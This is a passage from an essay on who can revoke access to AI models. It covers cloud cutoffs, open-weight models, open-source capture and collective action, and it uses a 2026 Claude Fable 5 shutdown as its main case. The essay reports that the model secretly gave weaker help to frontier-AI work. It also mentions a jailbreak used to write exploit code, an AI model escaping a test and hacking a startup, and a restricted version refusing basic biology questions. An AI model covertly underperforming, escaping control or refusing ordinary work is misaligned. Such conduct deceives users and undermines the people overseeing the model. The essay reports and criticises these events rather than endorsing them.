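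Anthropic wrote in the 319-page document published with Claude Fable 5 that the model would give less effective help with building frontier AI, such as designing AI chips or building the software that trains large models. These limits would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*). Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

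Secret limits are an unusually bad way to revoke access, even if they affect few people. A researcher who receives a deliberately weakened answer doesn't know it was weakened, so she has no reason to appeal or try another model. Researchers who receive normal answers can't be sure that theirs weren't weakened too.

In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, replied that Anthropic was using its own best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried the same, which would worsen the imbalance of power. Both points may be correct, because a rule that slows dangerous competitors also slows harmless ones, and the company that enforces it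 benefits in both cases.

Anthropic apologised on June 10, a day after the release, and made the limits visible. Fable began openly passing such requests to an Opus model. This gave users notice and a chance to go elsewhere, but not the missing capability. Andrew Ng, formerly of the research team Google Brain, complained in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that Fable still would not use its latest abilities to help AI researchers.

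### The order of June 12

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its compute, set off the next dispute. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's security safeguards, and the company told the Trump administration about it on the evening of June 11. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

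Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

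In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific reasons. It understood that the government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way to make a model do something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process that Congress had set out in law.

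The government described a more serious threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Sacks said the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. He said Amodei had refused to fix or withdraw the model, and that the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), but a source close to Anthropic told the outlet that the company had never refused to fix anything.

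Anthropic later tested the jailbreak on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had used Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could write the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom it had shared Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. The public evidence favours Anthropic on how dangerous the jailbreak was, though it doesn't show who refused what on Friday.

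On June 26 the government let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the order. Fable returned on July 1 in a more restricted form, with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reported complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and a significant amount of compute for testing.

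### How Fable's users stood on the five questions

Fable's users depended on at least two parties that could end their access. Anthropic could change or remove the model, and the government could order it to do so. Amazon, a major supplier, had no such authority, but its report was enough to start the process.

The order's legal grounds were doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order cited a rule about military intelligence users from a few countries, but covered foreign nationals from every country. It also questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export at all, because the model's weights never leave the company's servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible, but said the letter contained no standards and rested on contested facts.

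Customers had almost no notice, because the shutdown came less than five hours after the letter. They also had little effective means of appeal. Legion LegalTech, a California company whose software team included Canadians working in Canada, sued the government on June 23, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case after the models came back, according to a notice from its own lawyers, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The suit therefore never established whether the order was legal.

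Another of Anthropic's disputes shows how slowly courts resolve such questions. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A federal judge ruled in late August that the Pentagon had acted illegally (Fortune, 2026). A ruling that takes nearly six months is little help to a small firm that has lost access to a model for three weeks.

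Most customers had a reasonable fallback, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. The company's head of product management had put Fable 10 to 20 points ahead of Opus 4.8 and other frontier models, so users lost a clear improvement, but they had only had it for three days. Legion called the harm to its business "existential", which seems exaggerated, since its competitors lost Fable at the same time. The UK's AI Security Institute was worse off in one respect, because it was in the middle of testing Fable and could not test a different model instead.

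The same order would have done more damage a year later, when more firms had built products around Fable. Some might not have known they depended on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check their sales, coding and customer-service tools for hidden connections to the models, since some tools automatically switch to a provider's newest model.

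The order may also have changed how AI companies behave. President Trump had set up a programme ten days earlier in which developers could voluntarily let the government examine new models before release. In July a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, how the government could make the next company cooperate. According to S&P Global (2026), he answered that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also said that the June order had needed no review by other departments. The programme is not very voluntary if a company that declines to join can lose its best product in an afternoon. This is close to what Pettit had in mind, and it happened to a company that investors had recently valued at $965 billion.

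Competition restrained Anthropic more than it restrained the government. Anthropic was short of compute, so it had planned to remove Fable from its subscriptions after the first two weeks and charge for each use. In July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credits competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since few people would pay $100 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. A good fallback can discourage a provider from withdrawing access, but it protects less against a government with authority over every leading provider in the country. OpenAI's models also went through government review that summer.

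### Accounts, clouds and chips

Providers can cut off a whole country without a government order. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would start blocking their API traffic on July 9. It had never officially offered its service there, but many developers had found ways to use it. They had about two weeks' notice and no real appeal, since the ban was based on their location, not their conduct. They had unusually good alternatives, because Chinese AI companies competed to offer them free tokens and help with switching, and Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers through its cloud. Developers in a country without its own AI companies would have had a harder time.

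Cloud companies can cut off a customer no matter which AI model it runs. Three disputes over Microsoft's services in 2025 show how much the grounds can vary, although two mainly concerned email and office software.

In July the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services, evidently because of the sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for the services, had received no warning and was not breaking any Indian or American law. Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off, before the court decided the case. Microsoft explained little in public, so it is unclear whether it believed European law left it any choice.

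The second case involved Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported in August that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In September the company said it had found evidence for parts of the report, and it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It had reviewed its own business records, not the stored material, so it did not confirm everything in the report. According to *The Guardian*, the unit had already moved the data off Microsoft's servers and planned to use Amazon's cloud.

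The facts of the third case are the most disputed. In February, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. It acknowledged talking with the court about disconnecting Khan, but public accounts don't make clear who made the decision. The court later chose to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product, which suggests the episode worried it.

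Unit 8200 seems to have recovered most easily, as expected of a military unit with a large budget and other cloud companies competing for its business. Losing access hurts users most when they have few alternatives, so a cloud company's power to withdraw it affects small actors more than large ones.

Governments can also restrict access to AI by controlling chips. In June, experts had doubted that American export rules covered the remote use of a model. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 applies to the chips instead. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers who could not import certain Nvidia chips had been renting them in other countries.

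This rule does better than the June letter on the second question, because it is public and applies to every company in the same position. It does less well on appeal, because a Chinese developer that rents from a foreign data centre probably has little say in a licence decision about somebody else's chips.

The rule could also affect small actors elsewhere, even though it isn't about them. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Suppose Moonshot were the only company publishing strong open models, and each was five months behind the frontier at release. With a release every six months, users' lag would grow from five months to eleven before each new release, averaging eight. With a release every twelve months, it would grow from five months to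 seventeen, averaging eleven. Other companies also publish open models, which would reduce the effect, but several of the best are Chinese and face the same rule.

### The case for keeping access revocable

A provider that can withdraw access can also stop people from misusing its model. Anthropic kept records of Fable's traffic for 30 days to detect and stop attacks spread over many requests. When it learned of Amazon's technique, it could train a new classifier and apply it to every user at once. Moonshot can do nothing comparable for copies of K3 already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but someone planning a cyberattack would keep the old one.

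Revocation can restrain powerful users as well. Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 at least forced the unit to find another supplier. A general who used a model on a company's servers to plan a coup would risk the company noticing and cutting him off, a risk he would avoid if he had the model's weights and his own chips. This protection fails if the plotter runs the company, because he decides whose access to withdraw.

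Some legislators want the government to have a standing power of this kind. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked a startup. If an AI system is itself causing the harm, its operator may have to shut it down before anyone can hold a hearing.

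Cutting someone off from one model does little if they can get the same help from another. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June order took Fable away from everyone and left attackers with at least eight other models that could do what had alarmed the government. Revocation does the most good when no other model has the dangerous capability, but that is also when it hurts honest users most, because they have no equal substitute.

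The benefits of being able to withdraw access mostly come from stopping particular people quickly, which doesn't require unlimited discretion. A provider could suspend a suspicious account immediately, give its reasons and let somebody outside the company review the decision. A government could have emergency powers that expire after a few days unless a judge extends them. In Pettit's view, rules like these would reduce domination even though they leave the power to interfere in place, because whoever used it would have to answer to someone.

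### Open weights on several clouds

Customers using several clouds would still have lost access to Fable. Anthropic sold it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, but every sale depended on Anthropic's consent, and the order applied to Anthropic. A second cloud doesn't help much unless the user has the weights to run on it.

| What happens | Closed model through an account | Open weights on one cloud | Open weights on clouds in several countries |
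|---|---|---|---|
| The developer bans the user | The user loses the model | No effect | No effect |
| A cloud company closes the user's account | The user loses the model if they bought it through that cloud | The user must find another cloud | The user moves to a cloud they already use |
| A government orders its country's clouds to drop the user | The user loses the model if the provider or its cloud is in that country | The user must find a cloud abroad | The user moves to a cloud abroad |
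| The developer stops publishing weights | No effect | The user keeps an ageing model | The user keeps an ageing model |

A government would also struggle to recall published weights. American export rules exempt software already widely available, according to the Harvard Law Review. But Rozenshtein considers unpublished weights the clearest fit for export controls, because they are the actual technology. A letter forbidding an American company to publish a model might therefore have a stronger legal basis than the order about Fable. Open weights protect access to the models people already have better than they protect access to new ones.

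Adding clouds helps only against problems that affect one cloud at a time. Let p be the chance that any one cloud cuts the user off in a given year for its own reasons, and c the chance of an event that makes all of them do so at once. With n clouds,

chance of losing them all = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

Suppose p is 2% and c is 0.5%. A user with one cloud has a 2.5% chance of being cut off during the year. A second cloud reduces this to 0.54%, and a third to 0.501%. These percentages are invented, but for any small values, the second cloud removes most of the risk that extra clouds can remove, and the common risk c remains however many the user adds.

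The common risk comes mainly from sanctions and chips. All five hyperscalers are American, so a firm that spreads its work over Amazon, Google and Microsoft still depends on one government. A cloud provider based elsewhere reduces that dependence but probably runs on Nvidia chips, and the November rule shows that the United States can attach conditions to those chips even when they are in another country. Chinese clouds are more independent of the US government, but they depend on the Chinese government and have far less compute.

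The arrangement therefore protects an ordinary firm well against a developer's ban or a dispute with one cloud company. A company under American sanctions or a small state in a dispute with the United States gets much less protection and would need its own chips.

Preparation also makes a large difference. A firm that plans to run its own copy of a model in an emergency should already have an account with a second cloud provider and have tested the model there. Even then, chips may not be available when it needs them. For the few jobs that can't stop, it could keep a smaller model on a computer in its own office. The answers would be worse, but nobody else could switch it off.

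## Who gained from open-source software

A firm that keeps its own copy of a model and has accounts with several clouds can survive most bans, but it must still pay someone to run the model. The second half of the fourth premise is that the gains from a free model do not simply go to the companies that collect those payments. The same problem has existed for decades with open-source software, which anyone may use, change and redistribute.

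Capture happens when the owners of a scarce complement take most of the gain from something that is free to all. A complement is a product people need in order to use another one, such as ink for a printer. Suppose a shop pays $100 a month for a booking system, of which $60 goes to the software's developer and $40 to a company that runs it on its servers. If the developer makes the software free and many companies rent out servers, competition keeps the server price near $40 and the shop saves $60. If only one company rents out servers, it can raise its price to $100, because the system is still worth that much to the shop, and collect the $60 that used to go to the developer.

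If many companies rent out servers but all need the same scarce chips, they will bid up the price of those chips, and the chip maker may end up with much of the $60.

People who need a product that complements free software have to accept the terms of that product's owner, so control tends to go to whoever earns the money. Some companies therefore give software away. Lee, Li and Widder (2026) note in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* that firms often contribute to free software because it lowers their costs, expands their market or makes a related product cheap while they keep an advantage elsewhere.

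### Elasticsearch and Redis

Elasticsearch is a program for searching large collections of documents and records. The company Elastic developed it and published it under a licence that let anyone use the code commercially, including by selling it as a service. In 2015 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began selling it as Amazon Elasticsearch Service. AWS's customers could then use the program without paying Elastic.

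In January 2021 Elastic changed the licence for new versions of Elasticsearch to stop cloud companies from selling it as a service without Elastic's agreement. In the blog post *Amazon*, Elastic's founder accused AWS of misusing the Elasticsearch trademark and of letting customers think the two companies ran the service together. He also believed that AWS had used code that a third party had copied from Elastic's paid features.

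AWS replied a week later that it would fork the last open version, meaning copy it and develop it separately. It denied forcing Elastic to do anything. In *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*, AWS managers wrote that Elastic wanted to shut others out of the hosting business so that its own business could grow. They added that AWS had made more than 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the free search library underneath Elasticsearch, on which Elastic had partly built its business.

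The fork, later named OpenSearch, took considerable work. The project counts 650 pull requests (proposed code changes) and around 56,000 files.

Redis, a database that keeps data in a computer's memory for speed, went through a similar cycle in about a year. In March 2024 its developer, also called Redis, adopted a licence that requires anyone selling the program as a service to publish the code of everything they use to run that service. AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap then backed a fork called Valkey, according to the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the fork.

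Redis's chief executive, Trollope (2025), wrote in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* that cloud providers had taken the profits from free software without contributing in proportion. He said the company's earlier licence change had achieved its aim, since AWS and Google now maintain their own fork, but had damaged its relationship with other developers. AWS disputed that Redis had been one company's work, saying that many outsiders had also contributed and that Redis employees had decided which contributions to accept.

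Both companies went back to an open licence, Elastic in 2024 and Redis in May 2025. They chose the AGPL, which lets anyone sell the program as a service but requires them to publish any changes to it. Elastic denied that the earlier change had been a mistake, and said it could return because Amazon was now committed to its own fork and the confusion over names had mostly gone. Competition from the forks probably also played a part, although neither company gave that as its reason.

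The cloud companies did well in both disputes. AWS sold its search service throughout, and it also earns money when customers buy Elastic's own service on AWS, because that service runs on AWS's servers. But the cloud companies captured only part of the value. Elastic described itself in 2021 as a successful company and a market leader, and since a 2022 settlement it has run the only service on AWS that bears the Elasticsearch name. AWS now also has to pay engineers to maintain a program that Elastic used to develop for it.

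Users always had a free program, and the forks, OpenSearch and Valkey, limited what Elastic and Redis could impose on users. Starting forks of that size took sponsors as large as AWS and Google, though control has since spread somewhat. OpenSearch now belongs to a foundation whose members include SAP and Uber as well as AWS, and The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source* reported that Valkey had more than 700 contributors.

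Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 addresses the same problem by requiring larger hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot. This lets Moonshot claim a share of their income, which gives it a reason to keep publishing weights. Without such a condition, hosts are freer, but cloud companies may earn more from a model than its developer does.

### Android

Elastic lost business to a company that owned the complement to its free program. Google, by contrast, owned the complement to its own free program, Android. Google publishes Android's core code for any manufacturer to use but keeps its own apps closed, including the Play Store, where most Android users outside China get their apps. Few people want a phone without the usual apps, so manufacturers needed a Play Store licence, and Google attached conditions to it.

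The press release on *Google Android* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) describes the contracts the European Commission had examined. To get the Play Store, a manufacturer had to pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser. It also had to promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved. Separately, Google shared advertising revenue with manufacturers and phone networks that agreed not to pre-install a competing search service on an agreed range of devices.

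The promise about unapproved versions made the right to fork Android much less useful. A manufacturer could legally modify the code and sell phones that ran the result, but it risked losing the Play Store on all its other phones.

In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for abusing its dominant position. The EU's General Court annulled the part of the decision about revenue sharing in 2022 and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. On July 2, 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal. It held that the lower court was entitled to find a "status quo bias" in favour of pre-installed apps. Google had not shown that the quality of its services or its users' preferences were enough to explain users' behaviour.

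According to the Commission's figures from 2016, more than 95% of searches on Android devices went through Google, compared with less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. The gap suggests that the bias toward defaults can be strong, but the default may not explain the whole difference, because people who chose a Windows phone may have liked Microsoft's products more to begin with.

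Android's open code alone was not enough to sustain Huawei's phone sales outside China. In 2019, American sanctions stopped Google from supplying its apps for new Huawei phones, though Huawei could still use the code. Huawei kept selling phones in China, where Google's services were already unavailable, but its sales elsewhere fell sharply. Later restrictions on its chips hurt its phone business further.

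Manufacturers and buyers still gained a great deal from Android, because a free operating system helped make smartphones cheap. But Google kept search advertising, the most profitable part, and with it the power to decide which versions of Android could succeed commercially.

### The argument that open AI repeats the pattern

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West applied this history to AI in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They accept that openness has benefits, since outsiders can inspect an open model to some degree, reuse it and build on it. But to create and run AI systems, people also need data, human labour, programming tools, computing power and a way to reach customers. A few large companies control most of these things, so the paper concludes that openness alone does not disturb the concentration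 of power. It adds that these companies can use talk of openness to influence regulation, and can benefit from outsiders' work on their free tools.

The paper's claim about compute has held up well. Epoch AI's figures showed that the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute has risen since 2024, and Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia takes 80–90% of the revenue from AI accelerators, the chips that do most AI computation. The paper's point about data has also held up. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models whose developers disclosed their training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

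The list of companies that publish the leading models has changed more. Longpre and colleagues studied the complete download history of Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of them work for Hugging Face, which gave them access to records that outsiders can't see. After counting at most one download per user per day and excluding rarely used models, they had 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Old models get many downloads from automated software that never really uses them, so most of the comparisons count only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

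Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the United States as a whole accounted for 15.8% of downloads, behind China with 17.1%. People without a known affiliation had 33.8%, and international or online groups had 23.8%.

Those last two figures make model-building look more dispersed than it is. The leading account, with 16.4% of recent downloads, belonged to a community around LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers. This community mainly repackages other developers' models, often by compressing them. If a volunteer compresses an Alibaba model and uploads the result, its downloads are credited to the volunteer, although Alibaba paid for the training. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes such intermediaries as a new layer between developers and users. They make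 models easier to use, but they would have little to offer if Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped publishing theirs.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A cloud company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a hobbyist who tries ten models and keeps none adds ten downloads. The study shows that American companies lost their dominance in open models, but it can't show who earns money from them.

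The *Nature* argument was therefore right that open models would not spread ownership of compute. It is weaker if it also means that the same large American companies will control the models, since Moonshot and DeepSeek own no major cloud.

### Who shapes the program that runs models at home

People who run a model on their own computer avoid cloud providers entirely, so one would expect the least capture there. Many do this with llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary processors. Popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio depend on it.

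Lee and colleagues examined who develops the program. They collected the 7,681 pull requests that its maintainers had accepted by March 2026 and inferred each one's purpose from the files it changed. They identified the contributors' employers from email addresses and GitHub profiles, then compared the patterns with company statements, developers' blogs and discussions on the project's pages. Profiles are often incomplete, and the number of accepted changes is a better measure of work than of influence.

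Individual contributors made about 65% of the accepted changes in the project's first months but only about 30% by 2026. Chip companies and the core team made much of the rest. By March 2026 the program supported 17 kinds of hardware, including chips from Apple, Intel, Huawei, AMD and Qualcomm. Of the downloads labelled by hardware, 24.3% were for Nvidia's chips and 8.7% were for Apple's. Nvidia seems much less dominant on personal machines than in data centres, though downloads and revenue are hard to compare.

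Nvidia has gained influence over the part of llama.cpp meant to work with every manufacturer's chips, which uses Vulkan, an open standard for programming graphics cards. Nvidia's engineers contributed almost nothing to this part before late 2024 but made about half of the changes by 2026. One of their additions uses a feature that exists only on Nvidia's cards, and another developer immediately asked whether a version for all manufacturers could follow. The program still runs on AMD cards, but the addition makes Nvidia's cards relatively faster, even for people who chose the open standard to avoid depending on Nvidia.

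The companies that publish models do little to make them run. Across the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the typical model's developer contributed none. The core team made 34.4% of the changes, and people whose affiliation is unknown made another 30.2%. If these contributors lost interest, new models would still be free, but most laptop owners would have trouble using them.

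In February 2026 Gerganov and his team joined Hugging Face. The code kept its open licence. The move gave the team a more secure income, but it also put one company in charge of the main site for finding models, much of the work of converting them, and llama.cpp, the leading program for running them at home. The program can download models directly from Hugging Face, which makes that site the easy choice. Lee and colleagues think it is becoming a site that nearly everyone has to use.

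The study calls this capture, but its evidence shows dependence more clearly than profit. Hugging Face reportedly had annual revenue of about $70 million in 2023, a tiny fraction of what Nvidia or the hyperscalers earn. A user who already has a model and a copy of llama.cpp can keep both whatever the company does, and other programmers could fork the code. Hugging Face also turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly so that no single investor could sway its decisions. But it could still steer users later, and it has more opportunity to do so as the only institutional home of a free program.

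### Closed models' share of use and revenue

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models processed about 80% of the tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace from May to September 2025 and took about 96% of the revenue. If people mostly used open models instead, the owners of closed models would have less power over users.

Yet open models cost about 16% as much as closed models, weighted by use, and scored about 90% as well on a test of PhD-level science. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers across the whole market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones wherever an open one was cheaper and had better scores. The estimate is rough because OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, and a model with better benchmark scores may still be worse at a particular company's work.

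The usage figure is now out of date. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 11% of tokens in April 2026 to 36% in July on a similar service that Vercel runs for software companies. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) puts their share at a record 62% on August 22. On OpenRouter itself, the investor Tomasz Tunguz found that they had reached 69.1% of classifiable tokens.

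Revenue has moved much less. Open-weight models received 8.6% of spending on Vercel's service in July, up from under 4% in June. Most of the increase went to Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z.ai, whose newest models can do some of the demanding work that customers used to give only to closed models. Anthropic received 65% of July spending with only 30% of the tokens.

These services probably overstate the use of open models in the wider market. Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing to try open models, since it is designed to make switching easy. That bias strengthened his finding in 2025, because even these customers mostly chose closed models. It now makes the 69% figure weaker evidence of wider use. The figures also exclude people who use ChatGPT through a subscription or run models on their own machines.

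Open models' small share of revenue also does not prove capture. They earn little partly because they are cheap, so customers keep the savings. The revenue figures are more worrying for the future supply of open models, because a developer that processes a third of the tokens for a tenth of the money will find it harder to pay for its next training run.

### Defaults, bundles and the cost of switching

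Nagle and Yue suggest that customers paid more because of switching costs, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models, but they could not establish the reason. Switching costs can be high even when the new model is free. Suppose a firm pays $2,000 a month for a closed model and could save 84% by moving to an open one. Rewriting its instructions, testing the results and retraining staff might cost $20,000. The firm would need about a year to recover that, and by then it might want to switch again. A firm that spends $200,000 a month would recover the same cost in about four days.

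A switching cost that doesn't grow with use therefore holds back small customers most. Marketplaces reduce this cost. On Vercel's service, a customer can change models by editing one line of code, and three in four of the larger customers moved at least a tenth of their work between models in July. Since switching was so easy there, its cost can't explain much of Anthropic's 65% share of spending. Vercel attributes that share to the difference between what cheap models can do and what customers need.

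Office workers and phone users, by contrast, often use whatever AI their employer or phone maker has already installed. Microsoft can bundle its assistant with Word, and Google can bundle its own with Android phones. Even if a rival product is better, customers would have to find it, learn it and perhaps pay for it. To reach people who never look for alternatives, the developer of a good open model must find a distributor, and the companies with the most users usually have their own models to promote.

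### Linux, the web and competing hosts

Defenders of openness can respond with cases where the gains spread widely. Red Hat built a business on support for Linux, a free operating system, and IBM bought the company for $34 billion in 2019. Thousands of small firms host and design websites with WordPress, another free program. Anyone can set up a web page without asking the web's inventors for permission. Google itself began as a small company that ran Linux on cheap computers.

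Free software helped Google challenge much larger firms when it was a newcomer, but it did not stop Google from becoming one of the companies that now own the scarce resources people need alongside such software. WordPress, by contrast, has been hard for any one company to capture because so many companies can offer cheap hosting.

Open models have produced some of the same competition. Nagle and Yue found 16 hosts selling DeepSeek-V3, whereas only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. With so many sellers, a host that tried to keep the gain from using a free model would lose customers, and open models' low prices suggest that customers get most of that gain. But the hosts still need chips, and when the hourly cost of renting them rose by about 30% in early 2026, chip owners could charge every host more.

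AI models differ from ordinary software mainly in their running costs. A small firm can run a free database or website on a rented server for perhaps $10 a month, so it hardly matters who owns the server. A private server for Kimi K3 costs about $39,000 a month. The server is nearly all of the cost of using Kimi K3, but only a small part of the cost of using the database or website. Small models that run on a laptop are much closer to ordinary software in this respect.

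A forked model is also harder to keep up to date than forked software. Programmers can update a forked database by changing its code a little at a time. People who fork K3 can fine-tune it, but keeping up with the frontier without Moonshot would take a new training run. The threat of a fork therefore restrains a model's developer less than it restrained Elastic or Redis.

AI models may be harder to use to lock in customers than a phone operating system. An Android app won't run on an iPhone without substantial changes, but most models accept the same plain English and the same files. A company that builds its own software can therefore use several models. An employee whose word processor comes with an assistant benefits less, because the employer and the software maker have already chosen the model.

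## Why many well-equipped people may still not act together

The fifth premise is that small actors can agree on an aim and work towards it together. Stopping a surveillance law or a takeover of a town's water company usually requires this, though customers who switch easily between models can keep prices down without talking to one another.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people with a shared interest often don't act together. If a group wins cleaner air or a lower tax, every member benefits, including those who did nothing. Each member who helps gives up their own time and money but receives only a small part of what their effort achieves. A self-interested member will therefore leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. A small group organises more easily when each member has a lot to gain. If three steelmakers would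 each gain $50 million from a tariff, any one of them might pay for the lobbying alone, while the millions of people who would pay slightly more for cars probably wouldn't organise at all.

### A million people who lose $20 each

Suppose a proposed measure would give one firm $10 million and cost a million people $20 each. Together they would lose $20 million, twice what the firm would gain. Suppose also that each person who objects raises the chance of defeating the measure by 1 in 100,000. The expected benefit to that person is

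$20 × 1/100,000 = $0.0002

A self-interested person won't spend $30 worth of time and effort objecting to a measure if the benefit to them is $0.0002. An AI tool that studies the measure and drafts the letter might reduce the cost to $1, but that is still 5,000 times the benefit. At Moonshot's price for Kimi K3, $0.0002 buys about 13 tokens of output, or roughly ten words.

The firm's decision is much easier because lobbying that raises the measure's chance of passing by 10 percentage points is worth $1 million to it. AI makes the firm's lobbying cheaper too.

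Each objection is worth $200 to the million people as a group, since it adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving them $20 million. The group would have gained from objections even at $30 each. Cheaper objections increase that gain, but the person who objects still pays the full cost of a benefit shared among a million people.

### What would change the decision

People do vote, sign petitions and join protests, often because they care what happens to others. Someone who values a dollar lost by a stranger at 15 cents would object even if objecting cost $30. If it cost $1, valuing the stranger's dollar at half a cent would be enough. By lowering the cost, the AI tool could therefore make a large difference among people who care a little about everyone else. If 10,000 of them objected, the chance of defeating the measure would rise by about 10 percentage points.

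This assumes that officials give an objection the same weight when it is cheap to produce. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including about 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies. If officials respond to AI-written letters by giving each one a thirtieth of its former weight, they cancel the benefit of cutting its cost from $30 to $1.

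AI could also help people find allies. Losses are rarely equal, and somebody who would lose $100,000 from the measure has an expected benefit of $1 from objecting, which is enough to cover the cost of objecting with the AI tool. A model that searches public records might identify the 200 small businesses with the most to lose and introduce them to one another. They would then be a small group with large stakes, and Olson expected such groups to organise more easily.

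When many people delegate to someone they trust, that person can have a strong reason to act for them all. If the law allows the million people to sue as a class, a lawyer who takes a quarter of a $20 million award earns $5 million. Trade unions and farmers' organisations must attract members who could otherwise free ride, and Olson argued that they do it by offering things only members can have, such as insurance. An AI agent could act as a delegate for very little money or effort if its user told it once to object to measures of a certain kind. But the user would have to trust the agent's supplier, and people often fail to notice when an AI adviser steers them.

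Conditional pledges address the fear of contributing to a failed effort. Suppose a $200,000 campaign would raise the chance of defeating the measure by 50 percentage points, and that this increase is worth $10 to each of the million people. An organiser could ask for pledges of $2 and collect the money only if 100,000 people sign up, so nobody would lose money if too few did. But each person may still hope that 100,000 others will pledge, because the campaign would then go ahead without their $2.

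The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a stronger version in 1998, in which the organiser pays a small bonus to everyone who pledged if the target isn't met. People who expect the effort to fail then have a reason to pledge. People who expect it to succeed are still tempted to free ride, so pledges work best in groups small enough that each member's pledge might decide the outcome.

### Helping groups agree

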